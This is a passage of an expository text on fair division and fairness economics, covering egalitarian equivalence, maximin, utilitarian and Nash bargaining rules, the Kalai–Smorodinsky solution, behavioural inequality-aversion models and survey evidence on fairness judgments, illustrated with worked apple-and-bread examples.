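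Cal has more of both goods than Ann, which is harder to defend. Ann envies Cal, and an outsider could see why without knowing their tastes. The reference bundle contains 12 loaves, which Ben and Cal value and Ann does not. Ben and Cal therefore need a lot to match the bundle, while 12 apples are enough for Ann.

A different reference bundle gives a different result. Each row of the table shows an efficient and egalitarian-equivalent division.

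| Reference bundle | Ann | Ben | Cal | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 loaves | Nothing | 27 loaves | 27 apples | Ann envies Cal |
| 12 apples, 12 loaves | 12 apples | 18 loaves | 15 apples, 9 loaves | Ann envies Cal |
| 13.5 apples, 10.125 loaves | 13.5 apples | 16.875 loaves | 13.5 apples, 10.125 loaves | None |
| 16 apples, 7 loaves | 16 apples | 15 loaves | 11 apples, 12 loaves | Ben envies Cal |
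| 21.6 apples | 21.6 apples | 10.8 loaves | 5.4 apples, 16.2 loaves | Ben envies Cal |

With 27 loaves as the reference bundle, Ann gets nothing, because the loaves are worth nothing to her. Only the reference bundle of 13.5 apples and 10.125 loaves avoids envy, and even then Cal has as many apples as Ann, plus ten loaves. With two people, every envy-free allocation is egalitarian-equivalent. Thomson reports that with three or more people there are economies where every efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocation gives one person at least as much of every good as another, and more of at least one good.

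A common choice is a reference bundle that contains the goods in the same proportions as the stock, which here means equal numbers of apples and loaves. This guarantees that nobody does worse than under the equal split. We can start with a bundle of 9 apples and 9 loaves for each person and increase all three bundles together for as long as some division of the stock could make everyone that well off. In the example, the limit is 12 apples and 12 loaves, so each person ends up as well off as they would be with a third more of both goods than the equal split gives them.

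The result is also equitable, meaning everyone values their own bundle at the same fraction of the whole stock. That fraction is four ninths (12/27 for Ann, 36/81 for Ben and 24/54 for Cal).

Egalitarian equivalence is most useful where no-envy fails. Thomson reports that efficient egalitarian-equivalent allocations exist even if people dislike mixtures, and quite generally when people have to produce the goods. Dora and Emil could not avoid envy in any efficient allocation of bread and rest. When Dora keeps 32 loaves and Emil gets 8, they envy each other, but each finds their own bundle exactly as good as 20 loaves and four hours of rest. Dora values that bundle at 20 + 12 = 32, and Emil values it at 20 + 8 = 28.

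Dora and Emil also pass a test called balanced envy, which Daniel proposed in 1975. It requires that each person envy as many people as envy them. Pazner objected that an allocation could pass this test and still contain a lot of envy.

### More bread, or different tastes

Supporters of egalitarian equivalence can also point to resource monotonicity, which requires that nobody become worse off when there are more goods to divide. The equal-income market can violate this requirement.

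Suppose Quinn makes meals that each take one apple and one loaf and has no use for leftovers, while Rosa wants only apples. They split 30 apples and 10 loaves equally, so each starts with 15 apples and 5 loaves. The market price is one apple per loaf, so Rosa sells her bread for 5 apples and ends up with 20. Now suppose there are 12 loaves instead. Bread is less scarce and its price falls to half an apple, so Rosa gets only 3 apples for her 6 loaves and ends up with 18.

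| Rule | With 10 loaves | With 12 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-income market | Quinn 10 meals, Rosa 20 apples | Quinn 12 meals, Rosa 18 apples |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference bundle in proportion to the stock | Quinn 7.5 meals, Rosa 22.5 apples | Quinn 8.6 meals, Rosa 21.4 apples |
| Egalitarian equivalence, reference bundle always two apples per loaf | Quinn 10 meals, Rosa 20 apples | Quinn 10 meals, Rosa 20 apples |

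Rosa loses under the first two rules but not under the third, because the proportions of the reference bundle stay the same when the stock changes. But fixed proportions no longer guarantee that everyone does at least as well as under the equal split. If the reference bundle contains only apples, for example, Ben gets 10.8 loaves, which are worth 21.6 to him, while an equal split would be worth 27.

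Moulin and Thomson showed in 1988 that this conflict is very general. No efficient rule can be resource-monotonic in every ordinary economy and also ensure that nobody gets at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. The conflict remains even if we replace the second requirement with a guarantee that each person is at least as well off as they would be with 1% of the whole stock, or any smaller percentage above zero. The proof uses people who, like Quinn, want goods in nearly fixed proportions. But Ann, Ben and Cal would all gain if there were 30 loaves instead of 27. The market would then give Ann 19 apples, Ben 19 loaves, and Cal 8 apples and 11 loaves.

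Thomson considers a similar requirement for a change in one person's tastes. Nobody else is responsible for the change, so the others should all gain or all lose. Suppose Ann stops liking apples and now values only bread. In the equal-income market, the price of a loaf rises from one apple to two. Ben's utility falls from 36 to 27, while that of Cal, who now sells bread, rises from 18 to 27. Under egalitarian equivalence with equal numbers of apples and loaves, Ben's utility falls from 36 to 34.7 and Cal's from 24 to 23.1, so both lose. Thomson proved that no rule that always picks an efficient envy-free allocation can meet this requirement in general.

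### Helping the worst-off person

The maximin rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Economists associate this aim with the philosopher John Rawls. If we apply it to utilities, we choose the allocation that maximizes

min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

With the utilities from the start of the example, the best we can do is make everyone equally well off. To reach a utility of *u*, Ann needs *u* apples, Ben needs *u*/2 loaves and Cal needs *u* items. Together they need 2.5*u* items, so *u* is 21.6. Ann gets 21.6 apples, Ben gets 10.8 loaves, and Cal gets 5.4 apples and 16.2 loaves.

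This is the egalitarian-equivalent division whose reference bundle is 21.6 apples. Each apple adds one to the utility of whoever receives it, so equal utilities mean that all three people are as well off as they would be with 21.6 apples each. Ben envies Cal, who has more of both goods.

The result also depends on the scale of each utility function. If we write Ann's utility as 2*a* instead of *a*, each apple counts double, so she needs fewer apples to reach the same utility. Everyone now ends up with a utility of 27. Ben gets 13.5 loaves, and Cal gets 13.5 of each. Ann gets 13.5 apples, 8.1 fewer than before, because we wrote down the same tastes on a different scale.

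Supporters of maximin can reply that the utility numbers are supposed to measure how well off people are, so if Ann is twice as well off with an apple as we thought, she needs less help. But this reply requires interpersonal comparisons of well-being, which we cannot make from people's choices between apples and bread.

We could instead set the value of the whole stock to 1 for each person. Maximin then gives the equitable division of 12 apples, 18 loaves, and 15 apples and 9 loaves. This removes the arbitrary factor of two, but it assumes that Ann with all the food would be as well off as Ben with all the food.

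In 1976, Varian suggested a way to pursue Rawls's aim without utility numbers. He counted a person as worst-off if nobody envies them, and tried to reduce the number of people that person envies, to none if possible. In the equitable division, Ann and Ben both count as worst-off because nobody envies them, but only Ann envies anyone. Removing her envy of Cal leads back to an envy-free allocation.

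### The greatest sum

Utilitarians add up everyone's utility and choose the allocation with the greatest total. In the example, an apple adds one to the total whoever gets it. A loaf adds two if Ben gets it, one if Cal does and nothing if Ann does. Utilitarians would therefore give Ben all 27 loaves, and the total is 81 however the three divide the apples.

Every division of the 27 apples leaves somebody envious. Cal values Ben's loaves at 27 apples, so Cal envies Ben unless Cal has all the apples. But then Ann has nothing and envies Cal.

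The sum also depends on the scale of each person's utility numbers. If we double Ann's, each apple adds two to the total when she gets it and one otherwise, so she gets all the apples and Cal gets nothing. The utilitarian rule gives her more because it favours people who turn goods into utility easily, whereas maximin responds to the same change by taking apples away from her.

Relative utilitarianism sets the value of the whole stock to 1 for each person, but this does not help Cal. An apple is then worth 1/27 to Ann and 1/54 to Cal, while a loaf is worth 2/81 to Ben and 1/54 to Cal. Because Cal likes both goods equally, someone else values each item more, so Ann gets all the apples and Ben gets all the loaves.

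### The greatest product

If we multiply utilities instead of adding them, the scale of each person's utility no longer matters. Doubling Ann's utility numbers doubles the product for every allocation, so the same allocation still has the greatest product. Maximizing the product also protects people from getting nothing, since a single utility of zero makes the whole product zero.

In the example, the product is greatest at the equal-income market result, where it is 18 × 36 × 18 = 11,664. The equitable division gives 12 × 36 × 24 = 10,368, and the maximin division gives about 10,078.

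The market result gives the highest product of utilities because each item goes to the person whose utility it raises by the largest percentage. A small percentage gain for one person raises the product by the same percentage.

| Person | Utility | One more apple adds | One more loaf adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Ben | 36 | 1/36 | 1/18 |
| Cal | 18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |

Every item already belongs to somebody for whom it adds 1/18, and nobody would get more than that from any item, so no transfer can increase the product.

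Suppose an apple and a loaf each cost 1/18. Each person has 18 items, so each bundle costs 1. Everyone has spent the same amount, and only on goods that give them the most utility for their money, as in an equal-income market.

The argument works for any additive utilities. Suppose person *i* gains v_ig from each unit of good *g*, and let p_g be the largest value of v_ig/uᵢ for anyone. At the greatest product, people hold only goods for which their own v_ig/uᵢ equals p_g. If x_ig is the amount that person *i* holds, the cost of their bundle is

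Σ p_g · x_ig = Σ v_ig · x_ig / uᵢ = uᵢ/uᵢ = 1.

The last step relies on the separate values adding up to the person's utility. When utilities are not additive, the greatest product can differ from the market result.

### Two solutions to the bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked what two people should expect to gain when they can cooperate in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill and know each other's tastes. If they fail to agree, both get a utility of zero.

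In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and the product of their gains, 60, is larger than for any other swap. Because each person's utility scale is arbitrary, we cannot conclude that Bill did better than Jack. If they could also use money, and utility simply measured money, Nash's solution would give them equal profits.

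Nash reached the product rule from four requirements:

- **Efficiency:** the two do not settle for an outcome if both could gain more.
- **Symmetry:** if their possible gains are the same, they gain the same amount.
- **Independence of scale:** multiplying one person's utility numbers does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, they still choose it.

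His proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the greatest product occurs where both people gain 1. No possible outcome then has total gains above 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of such an outcome would give a larger product. We can therefore enlarge the set of options to a symmetric one in which total gains never exceed 2. Efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1) from the enlarged set. Removing the extra options does not remove (1, 1), so by the last requirement it is also the solution to the original problem.

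In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that replacing the last of the four axioms with individual monotonicity leads to a different solution. Suppose new options leave Sam's greatest possible gain unchanged and, for any given gain to Sam, let Tess gain at least as much as before. Individual monotonicity requires that Tess not end up with less.

Their solution gives people gains in proportion to the most that each could have gained. If the gains are g₁ and g₂, and the greatest possible gains are M₁ and M₂, it selects the efficient outcome where

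g₁/M₁ = g₂/M₂.

Suppose Sam and Tess can gain up to 100 between them, but Tess can gain at most 50. Under the Nash rule they gain 50 each, because that maximizes the product of their gains. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule Sam gains 66.7 and Tess 33.3, so each gets two thirds of the most they could gain.

### Which axiom should go?

Without the limit on Tess, both rules would give Sam and Tess 50 each. The limit rules out only options they would not have chosen, so Nash saw no reason for it to change the agreement. He argued that if two rational people consider an outcome fair, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the other outcomes. Sam and Tess could agree in advance that she will not ask for more than 50, and still split the gains equally.

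Critics reply that a real limit differs from a voluntary promise. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that Nash's axiom requires the same choice even when losing options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power. Sam can point out that 50 is the most Tess could gain, but only half of what he could gain.

*Bargaining and Justice* (1985), which applies bargaining theory to principles of justice, also argues against the axiom and rejects the economist Frederik Zeuthen's account of bargaining, which the Nash rule formalizes. In that account, the person who would lose proportionally less by accepting the other's offer makes the next concession. Suppose Sam asks for 80, leaving 20 for Tess, and Tess proposes 50 each. Sam would lose 30 of his 80 (37.5%) by giving way, and Tess would lose 30 of her 50 (60%), so Sam concedes. The person who concedes is always the one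 whose proposal has the smaller product, here 1,600 against 2,500, so the two move towards the greatest product.

The case for individual monotonicity is strongest when new options appear. Suppose Sam and Tess have three plans. The first gives Sam 100 and Tess nothing, the second gives Tess 100 and Sam nothing, and the third gives them 75 each. They can also choose between the plans by lottery. Both rules select 75 each. Then they discover a fourth plan, which gives Sam 100 and Tess 70. The Nash rule selects it, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. Tess loses 5, even though the most she could get for any given gain to Sam is at least as high as before.

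The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead selects a lottery with a 77% chance of the new plan and a 23% chance of the plan that gives everything to Tess. Each person can then expect about 76.9, so both benefit from the discovery.

But the rule does this by giving weight to outcomes that nobody expects. When Tess can gain at most 50, Sam gets two thirds of the total because he could in theory have gained 100, even though Tess would then have received nothing and would never have agreed. The two axioms therefore differ in whether they let an option that somebody would reject strengthen the other person's claim.

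Peitler requires that people become neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off by randomizing over their actions. He finds that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both fail this requirement, and that his two axioms, together with some standard ones, select relative utilitarianism. With the limit on Tess, that rule gives her and Sam 50 each, and in the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, it leaves Cal with nothing.

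### What people bring to the bargain

We can apply both bargaining rules to Ann, Ben and Cal, but with more than two people, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's equal fractions of everyone's greatest possible gain may leave room for one person to gain more at nobody's expense. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) proves that one solution satisfies a suitable set of axioms for any number of people. This solution raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

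If the three people get nothing unless they agree, the Nash rule gives the same division as a market in which they have equal incomes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the equitable division, since each person could gain at most the whole stock.

Now suppose they keep the equal split if they fail to agree. Ann then needs at least 9 apples, Ben at least 13.5 loaves and Cal at least 18 items, which makes 40.5 items in all. They bargain over the other 13.5, and an extra item can go to any of them. The problem is symmetric when we measure gains in items, so the axioms that the two rules share settle it. Each person gets 4.5 more items than their minimum. Ann gets 13.5 apples, Ben gets 18 loaves, and Cal gets 13.5 apples and 9 loaves.

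Under the Nash rule, then, Ann gets 18 apples if everyone would get nothing without an agreement, but 13.5 if they would get the equal split. The equal split would give Ann half the utility she gets in the first case, but it would give Ben three quarters of his and Cal all of his, so having it as the fallback strengthens their position more than hers. Both rules divide the gains from agreement and take as given what people would have without it. If Ben owned the whole stock at the start, neither rule would give Ann or Cal anything, because his owning everything is already efficient.

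Attitudes to risk matter as well, because Nash's utility numbers reflect how people choose between gambles as well as how they rank bundles. With the utility *a*, Ann finds an even chance of 27 apples as good as 13.5 apples for certain. Suppose she is more cautious and has the utility √*a*, so that she would accept 6.75 apples instead, although she ranks bundles as before. If the alternative to agreement is nothing, the Nash rule now gives her 10.8 apples instead of 18, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her 6.75 instead of 12. The equal-income market still gives her 18. It is hard to see why she should deserve less for being cautious, even though a cautious person may well accept less in a real negotiation.

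### The rules compared

The table applies five tests to each division: efficiency, no-envy, the equal-division guarantee, egalitarian equivalence, and whether the result stays the same when we multiply one person's utility numbers. For the bargaining rules, the brackets show what people have if they do not agree.

| Rule | Ann | Ben | Cal | What we need to know | Tests failed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
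| Equal split | 9 apples, 9 loaves | 9 apples, 9 loaves | 9 apples, 9 loaves | The stock and the number of people | Efficiency |
| Equal-income market | 18 apples | 18 loaves | 9 apples, 9 loaves | What each person would buy at each price | Egalitarian equivalence |
| Superfairness with efficiency (one of many results) | 16 apples | 17 loaves | 11 apples, 10 loaves | How each person ranks bundles | Egalitarian equivalence |
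| Egalitarian equivalence (reference bundle in proportion to the stock) | 12 apples | 18 loaves | 15 apples, 9 loaves | How each person ranks bundles | No-envy |
| Maximin | 21.6 apples | 10.8 loaves | 5.4 apples, 16.2 loaves | Utility levels that we can compare between people | No-envy, equal-division guarantee, change of scale |
| Greatest sum | Any apples | 27 loaves, any apples | Any apples | Utility gains that we can compare between people | No-envy, change of scale; others depend on the apples |
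| Relative utilitarianism | 27 apples | 27 loaves | Nothing | Each person's utility as a fraction of their own maximum | No-envy, equal-division guarantee, egalitarian equivalence |
| Nash (nothing) | 18 apples | 18 loaves | 9 apples, 9 loaves | Choices between gambles, and the alternative to agreement | Egalitarian equivalence |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (nothing) | 12 apples | 18 loaves | 15 apples, 9 loaves | The same, and each person's greatest possible gain | No-envy |
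| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky (equal split) | 13.5 apples | 18 loaves | 13.5 apples, 9 loaves | As for the same rule above | Egalitarian equivalence |

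## How do people judge fairness, and do the behavioural models agree?

Unlike these rules, behavioural models treat fairness as one of people's motives. The four best known all describe people who will give up money for a fairer outcome. In one, people dislike gaps between payoffs; in another, they want an average share of the total; in a third, they return kindness for kindness; and in the fourth, they want a large total and a decent payoff for whoever has least.

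### Disliking gaps

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), describe a person who dislikes having less than others and also, though usually less strongly, dislikes having more. If two people have the payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, person *i*'s utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max{xⱼ − xᵢ, 0} − βᵢ · max{xᵢ − xⱼ, 0}.

A person who is $4 behind loses 4α, and a person who is $4 ahead loses 4β. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but below 1. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead does not mind whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other person. With a β of 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25.

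In a group of *n* people, each person averages the gaps between themselves and the others:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max{xⱼ − xᵢ, 0} − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max{xᵢ − xⱼ, 0}.

Gaps between two other people do not enter the formula.

We can now work out which offers a responder will refuse in the ultimatum game. Let the sum of money be 1 and the offer be *s*, with *s* below one half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so the responder's utility is *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the utility is 0. Accepting is at least as good when

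s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

| α | Smallest acceptable share | Out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1/3 | 1/5 | $2.00 |
| 3/4 | 3/10 | $3.00 |
| 1 | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| 4 | 4/9 | $4.44 |

The smallest acceptable share stays below one half, however large α is. Responders also accept every offer of half or more, because β is below 1 and they could remove any advantage over the proposer only by destroying the whole sum.

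A proposer offers half if their β is above 0.5, and as little as the responder will take if it is below 0.5. Even a completely selfish proposer therefore offers a third if they know that the responder's α is 1. A proposer who does not know α has to guess what the responder will take, and sometimes offers too little. These predictions fit the experiments fairly well. Of 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt collected from earlier studies, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% were below 20%. The pattern was much the same in Indonesia, where one group bargained over about three months' income.

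### Why the same people look selfish in a market

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a different game in four countries. Nine proposers each made an offer to one responder, who could accept or refuse the highest offer. In every country, the responder was getting almost all the money within about six rounds. This might seem to show that the proposers did not care about fairness.

Fehr and Schmidt explain it with the same formula. Suppose the sum is $100, one proposer has offered $90, and another has an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. If the second proposer bids less, he earns nothing, falls behind both the responder and his rival, and has a utility of −11.1. If he bids $91, he earns $9 and his utility is −4.1. The responder will be far ahead either way, so the second proposer may as well outbid his rival, who then has the same reason to bid again.

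In the ultimatum game, a single person can refuse an uneven split and make the payoffs equal, but no proposer in the market can. Fehr and Schmidt therefore expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most goods markets, because an employee who resents a low wage can work less hard.

### Equal payoffs or no envy?

People in these games divide money, and everyone wants more money, so anyone who has less than another person would also prefer that person's bundle. The games therefore cannot show whether people want equal satisfaction or an absence of envy. To find out, an experimenter would need goods that people value differently.

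Suppose the experimenter paid Ann $1 for each apple, Ben $1 for each apple and $2 for each loaf, and Cal $1 for each apple or loaf. In the equal-income market they would earn $18, $36 and $18. Nobody would envy anyone else's bundle, but Ann and Cal would each earn $18 less than Ben. The maximin division would pay each of them $21.60, but Ben would envy Cal, because Cal's bundle would earn Ben $37.80.

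According to the Fehr–Schmidt formula, Ann and Cal prefer the maximin division, where they earn more and nobody is ahead of them. Ben's utility in the market is 36 − 18β, so he prefers the maximin division only if his β is above 0.8. None of them gives any weight to envy in the economists' sense. The α in the formula is closer to ordinary envy, a dislike of others being better off.

### Shares, kindness and the worst-off

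In the model that Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published in 2000, people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff, a person in a group of *n* is happiest with a share of 1/*n*. Someone with $10 is therefore equally content whether the other two people have $10 each or $15 and $5. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, that person would prefer the equal payoffs. Engelmann and Strobel note in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) that a middle class with Fehr–Schmidt preferences would tax the rich to help the poor, while one with Bolton–Ockenfels preferences would see no reason to.

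Both of these models deal only with who gets what. EconPort's *Fairness*, an entry in an online handbook, distinguishes such preferences from those that depend on what the other person did. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, which is of the second type, people want to be nice to those who mean well by them and to hurt those who do not, and they infer a person's intentions from the payoffs that the person's action leads to. An offer of two dollars out of ten looks like an insult if the proposer could have offered five, but not if the proposer had nothing better to offer. This is more realistic, but it makes the model hard to apply, because a person's utility now depends on beliefs about other people's intentions. Rabin's version covers only two-person games.

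Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), proposed a formula that includes several of these motives. If A and B have the payoffs π_A and π_B, then B's utility is

U_B = w · π_A + (1 − w) · π_B.

The weight *w* equals ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind, and it falls by θ if A has behaved badly. With two people and no bad behaviour, the Fehr–Schmidt formula is the special case where ρ = β and σ = −α. Charness and Rabin thought that σ is usually positive, though no larger than ρ. The models therefore differ in how people treat someone better off than themselves. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, they would pay to reduce that person's payoff. In the Charness–Rabin model, they would pay a little to increase it, if the gain were large enough. In larger groups, people in the Charness–Rabin model care about the total payoff and the lowest payoff.

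To test this, Charness and Rabin asked students in Barcelona and Berkeley to choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and an anonymous partner. A hundred units of payoff were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| First option (partner, self) | Second option (partner, self) | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 31% | 69% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 (Barcelona) | 52% | 48% |
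| 400, 400 | 750, 375 (Berkeley) | 50% | 50% |
| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 67% | 33% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 27% | 73% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 78% | 22% |

About half the students gave up 25 units to move a partner from level with them to 375 units ahead. Nobody who dislikes unequal payoffs would do that. But almost a third refused to let the partner have 350 extra units at no cost to themselves, and nobody with a positive σ would refuse.

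Over all seven games, 97% of the choices were compatible with concern for the total and the worst-off, and 75% with dislike of gaps. But a model can score well on this count by allowing both options. When a model allowed only one, concern for the total and the worst-off predicted the choice correctly in 54 of 62 cases, and dislike of gaps did so in 49 of 106.

### Three models, three predictions

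Engelmann and Strobel designed an experiment for which the models make contradictory predictions. First-year economics students in Berlin chose between three ways of sharing money among three people. Each student chose as if they were person 2. The experimenters then assigned groups and roles at random, and in each group only the choice of the student assigned to be person 2 counted. In the version below, person 2 always gets 8 German marks, worth about $4, so self-interest does not affect the choice.

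| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Person 2's share | 28% | 33% | 42% |
| Model that predicts this choice | Charness–Rabin | Bolton–Ockenfels | Fehr–Schmidt |
| Students who chose it | 21 | 8 | 1 |

Option A has the largest total and the highest minimum, and option B gives person 2 exactly a third of the total. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts that person 2 will choose option C. In option A, person 2 is 8 behind one person and 3 ahead of the other, which lowers person 2's utility by 4α + 1.5β. In option C the gaps are 2 and 7, which lower it by α + 3.5β. This loss is smaller whenever α is at least as large as β. Choosing option C means taking money from the poorest person in order to take more from the richest, and only one student in 30 did so.

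In another version, person 2 got 7 marks from option A, 8 from option B and 9 from option C. Option C was now best both for a selfish student and for one who disliked gaps, but 23 of 30 students still chose option A.

The Fehr–Schmidt model did much better when the option it predicted was also the best one for the poorest person. In one such version, person 2 always got 5.6 marks, and the others got either 8.2 and 4.6 or 9.4 and 2.6. The Fehr–Schmidt model predicts the first option. The Bolton–Ockenfels model predicts the second, which brings person 2's share of the total closer to a third. Of 68 students, 57 chose the first, 4 the second and 7 something in between. But the first also had the larger total. When Engelmann and Strobel reversed this, so that helping the poorest reduced the total, the students split 25 to 27, with 16 in between.

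In an analysis of nearly all the versions together, a dislike of gaps between payoffs did not significantly help explain people's choices after allowing for the total and the lowest payoff. But concern for the total and the worst-off doesn't explain every choice either. When person 2 was the poorest and the lowest payoff was fixed, 10 of 30 students chose the option with the smallest total, which took 6 marks from the richest person and gave only 2 to the other person.

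Economics students may not be typical. In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) replied that the result depended strongly on who took part. In a later version of the paper, Fehr and colleagues say only that this was part of the reason, and report a much weaker preference for efficiency among people who did not study economics. The criticism seems fair, but it does not explain why some students paid to put a partner ahead. The share who did so was 48% in Barcelona, where most of Charness and Rabin's participants studied economics or business, and 50% in Berkeley, where participants came from a wider range of subjects.

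### Punishing people instead of correcting outcomes

In all the choices in these tables, the other people had done nothing to earn good or bad treatment. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, studied choices where they had. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either by taking $10 each or by keeping $18 and giving $2. The classmate could not refuse, but 76% of the students chose the even split.

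They then matched each student with two others. If one of these had divided the $20 evenly and the other had taken $18, the student could share $10 equally with the fair one or $12 equally with the unfair one, and the person left out would get nothing. 74% chose to share with the fair student, which cost them a dollar.

None of the models that look only at outcomes explains this. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the student's utility is 5(1 − β/2) with the fair partner and 6(1 − β/2) with the unfair one, so the unfair partner is better for every permitted β. In the Bolton–Ockenfels model, the unfair partner is also better, because the student's own payoff is higher and the student's share of the total is one half either way. Concern for the total or for the lowest payoff doesn't explain the choice either, since the total is larger with the unfair partner and the lowest payoff is zero either way.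 Rabin's idea that people answer unkindness with unkindness comes closer, but his model covers only two people, and the unfair student had been unkind to somebody else. In Charness and Rabin's full model for larger groups, people can withdraw their concern from anyone who behaves unfairly.

Charness and Rabin also found that a partner's earlier behaviour changes how people respond to the same offer. None of 36 students gave up 200 units to stop a partner from getting 800. But 9% of 32 students made that sacrifice after the partner had turned down 500 each, and 12% of 26 did after the partner had turned down 750 each. These rates are low, and much lower than the refusal rates in many ultimatum games. Returning kindness mattered even less. Charness and Rabin call Rabin's earlier explanation of helpful sacrifices misleading, because people make such sacrifices about as often when nobody has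 been kind to them.

α and β are also hard to treat as fixed traits. A Cornell student who divides the $20 evenly must value 10 above 18 − 16β, so β must exceed 0.5. A Berkeley student who prefers 400 each to keeping all 800 also needs a β above 0.5. Yet 76% chose the even split at Cornell and only 22% did at Berkeley. Only 16 of the 161 Cornell students stood to be paid, which may have made it easier to be generous, but the formula doesn't account for that.

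### The last price as a standard

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know what a shopkeeper earns, so they need a standard other than equal payoffs to judge a price. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, report telephone surveys of adults in Toronto and Vancouver. Each person heard a few short stories about firms and rated how fair each firm's action was.

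| What the firm did | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| A shop cut an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others were hiring at $7 | 83% |
| The same shop hired a replacement at $7 after the employee left | 27% |
| A grocer raised the price of lettuce by 30 cents because the wholesale price had risen by 30 cents | 21% |
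| A landlord raised the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant would have to move | 25% |
| A landlord raised the rent by an extra $40 a month on learning that the tenant had found a job nearby | 91% |
| A factory saved $20 on each table and did not lower its price | 47% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with the idea of a reference transaction, a relevant precedent that sets what each side is entitled to. It may be the last price the two sides agreed on, a posted price or the going rate. The customer, tenant or employee is entitled to its terms, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may not raise its profit by taking away the other side's terms, but it may pass on an entire loss. The current employee therefore has a claim to $9 an hour that the newcomer lacks.

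Respondents accepted that firms may pass on a rise in costs, but were evenly divided about whether firms may keep the saving when costs fall. Kahneman and colleagues had expected people to want prices to follow costs both up and down, but they report that this hypothesis was wrong.

People also turn down good deals because of what they think a price should be. In a study by Richard Thaler, people imagined lying on a beach while a friend went to buy them a beer. The median person would pay up to $2.65 if the beer came from a fancy hotel, but only $1.50 if it came from a run-down grocery store. At $2 they would refuse the grocer's beer but accept the hotel's, although they would be drinking the same beer on the same beach.

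It is hard to explain with any of the models why 75% of respondents accepted the landlord's decision to raise the rent to cover higher costs. The tenant lives on a fixed income, so the rise probably widens the gap between the two and hurts the one who is worse off. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that such judgments do not reflect distributional concerns. Fehr and Schmidt partly allow for this. They assume that people compare an outcome with some neutral reference, and they chose equal payoffs as that reference because students, unlike landlords and tenants, enter a laboratory as equals and draw their roles at random.

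Who benefits also matters. When a store found one last Cabbage Patch doll, a popular toy, a week before Christmas and auctioned it, 74% of respondents thought this unfair. Only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF.

### From what people think to what is fair

Kahneman and colleagues use "it is fair" only as shorthand for "a substantial majority thinks it is fair", and they claim no normative status for the rules they found. They also point out that a reference transaction serves as a standard for fairness because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just. People can come to accept terms they first thought unfair, and may then object when somebody changes them.

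The wording of a question can also change people's verdict. In one story, a company in a town with high unemployment and no inflation cut wages by 7%, and 62% of respondents called this unfair. In another, inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%, and only 22% called it unfair. The workers lost about the same purchasing power in both. People seem to treat their current wage as something they own, much as Knetsch's students treated their mugs. If fairness were simply what most people say it is, inflation could make an otherwise unfair loss of purchasing power fair.

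Having a stake in the answer also distorts people's judgements of fairness. After bargaining experiments, participants tend to describe whatever they did for their own benefit as fair. Surveys about strangers avoid most of this bias, and their results hold up reasonably well across groups. Researchers in Germany and Switzerland largely reproduced the Canadian answers. In Belgium, economics students, students' parents and 810 members of the general public gave much the same answers about how to share gains and losses. Income, age and education explained very little of the variation. But people in different countries do not always act alike. In Roth and colleagues' ultimatum games, Americans and Slovenians refused offers more often than people in Japan and Israel.

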